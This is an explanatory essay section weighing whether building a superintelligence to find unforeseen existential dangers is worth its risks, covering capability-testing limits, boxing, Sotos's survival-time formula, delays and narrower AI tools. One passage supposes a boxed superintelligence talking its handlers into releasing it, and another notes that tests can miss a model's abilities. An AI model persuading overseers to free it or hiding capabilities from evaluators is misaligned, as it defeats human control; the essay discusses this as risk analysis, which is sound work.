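*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) listed unknown threat models among the limits of testing. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart asked developers to openly state and defend their assumption that they had considered every relevant threat.

Testers can misjudge even a threat they know about. In one test of hacking ability, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them after several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can show that a system has an ability but not that it lacks one.

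The inequality is harder to satisfy than the table suggests, because *d* and *R* are not independent. Giving a machine more concepts that people lack would raise its chance of detecting Theory Z's danger, but also the chance that it could do something no tester had thought to look for.

A defender of building superintelligence can reply that a machine with good goals would not misuse what it knew. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a superintelligence that started out friendly would stay friendly, because a true friend does not want to become someone who would hurt you. But people would first have to make it friendly and confirm that they had succeeded. Barnett and Thiergart say that no one yet has even a theoretical method for determining whether a system is truly aligned, meaning that its tendencies would not lead it to cause harm in new situations.

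People might instead try to isolate the machine and let it only issue warnings. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) argues that an intelligence with no connection to the outside world is harmless, however clever it is. But he counts words as a connection, since they can start wars, so a machine that can warn people is not isolated in his sense. Bostrom also thought that a superintelligence might talk its handlers into releasing it by text alone. Letting the machine issue warnings therefore makes *a* greater than zero but also adds to *R*.

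### Research that creates dangers

Both of Torres's 2016 recommendations would speed up discovery, which can reveal a danger in time, as with Theory X. But a new theory can also give people a destructive ability that nobody had before, as nuclear physics did.

Sotos has a simple way to estimate how much this matters. Suppose that *N* people know how to destroy civilisation, and that each has the same small probability *P* of doing it in any year. The median time until somebody does is

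ln 0.5 / (*N* × ln(1 − *P*)).

With 3,000 such people and a probability of one in a million each, the median is 231 years. If research spreads the knowledge to 30,000 people, the median falls to 23 years. Sotos thinks biotechnology is already moving in this direction, so he is more worried about people with specialised software than about superintelligence. These numbers are only illustrative and assume that nobody finds a defence.

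Sotos argues that a superintelligence would add little to this risk, since adding one potential destroyer to 3,000 would shorten civilisation's median survival time by only 28 days. That figure holds only if the machine is no more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5% chance of destroying civilisation each year, which would make it as dangerous as about 50,000 biologists. By his formula, adding this machine to the original 3,000 biologists would reduce the median from 231 years to about 13.

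It may be hard to warn people of a danger without also showing them how to cause it. A superintelligence that searched for every way humanity could die out would produce a list that included methods of causing extinction as well as warnings. People could keep the list secret, but fewer experts could then check it.

### Slower development and narrower tools

The alternatives to building a superintelligence soon can miss some unseen dangers and still be the better choice, provided they leave humanity with a lower total risk.

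In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow its development until the world is ready. Even at Ord's rate, 14 more years would expose humanity to only about a 0.5% risk from unforeseen human-made dangers. If the risk from AI is now 10%, the delay would offset that exposure by lowering the AI risk to about 9.6%. Counting all the other dangers that superintelligence might have removed would roughly double the exposure, but the reduction in AI risk needed to offset it would still be small.

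A badly designed delay could fail to achieve even that. Bostrom warns that development might move to secret projects or less careful countries, and that hardware might keep improving, making progress explosive when the delay ended. He thinks a pause would do the most good late in development, because researchers could then study the system they were about to deploy. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For many of the parameter values he tries, his models suggest a late pause of months or a few years.

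People could also build narrower systems. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) argues against building superintelligence and for powerful AI tools that help people do what they already do best. Such tools might be enough for Torres's purpose, since a machine could have the concepts for Theory Z without being superintelligent. For example, a tool that modelled particle collisions could look for dangerous ones without being able to plan, persuade or write software.

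But such a tool would learn only about the subject people gave it, and they would not know which subject contained the danger. In some fields it would also be dangerous if misused. Sotos expects specialised software for biology to become the most serious near-term threat to civilisation, because a program that can recognise a deadly microbe may help somebody design one. He still rejects creating a benevolent superintelligence as protection, and compares doing so to building a god.

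More human science could reach Theory X, but not Theory Z if cognitive closure is real. It also helps with the many dangers for which people lack only measurements. A space telescope that watches for asteroids adds almost nothing to *R*, so it can be worth building even if it removes only a tiny risk. Faster research in every field would add more to *R*, because some of it would increase the number of people able to cause a disaster.

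Cognitive enhancement is the only one of these alternatives that would try to change human minds. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, have suggested creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide humanity through the eventual transition. This would be slow, since a child born in 2030 would probably not begin serious research until the 2050s. Nobody knows whether greater human intelligence would bring new concepts or only faster use of the old ones.

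If an enhanced physicist formed concept A, she would have as much difficulty as a machine in explaining it to everyone else. But her colleagues would have known her for years, and would have a better idea of her goals than of a machine's.
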